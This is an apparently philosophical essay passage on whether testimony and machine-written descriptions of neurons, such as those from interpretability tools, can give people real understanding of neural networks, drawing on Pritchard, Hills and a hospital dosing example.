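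Knowledge may be easier to pass on than understanding. Duncan Pritchard imagines a child who hears that faulty wiring burned the house down. The child now knows why the house burned down, but doesn't understand why without some idea of how wiring can start a fire. Alison Hills argues that someone who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words and draw the right conclusion in a similar case. Being told the reason doesn't guarantee either ability. But an electrician who heard the same sentence as the child would understand at once, so testimony can give understanding to people who already have the concepts to use it. Likewise, "This neuron adds 'John'" may be enough for a researcher to understand the neuron if they know how later layers use a neuron's output.

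Those who insist that understanding a neural network requires a person's own grasp of it have to assume that understanding can't be divided among people. They must then either accept that perhaps nobody understands a modern airliner or explain why a network is different. They also have to assume that the model reading a description doesn't itself understand it.

Defenders of shared understanding have to assume that people know whom to trust about what, and that the group can combine what its members understand when a new question comes up. Machine-written descriptions make it harder to know what to trust. Šekrst and Geld point out that we believe someone who says cilantro tastes like soap because people are generally reliable about such things. A natural language autoencoder has no comparable record for its claims about what an internal state does. Neuron descriptions at least have a measurable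 record of predicting activations, so a group can trust them for that purpose, as it would trust an instrument.

With an instrument, though, somebody in the group still has to understand what the readings are evidence of. If the model instead supplies the part of the understanding that no person has, the defenders must assume that the model understands, and a high prediction score doesn't establish that. Suppose a hospital asks why its model recommended the wrong dose and whether it will do so again. A team that can only pass the question to another model may get a reliable forecast, but the team can't say what would have had to be different about the patient or the prompt for the dose to be right.
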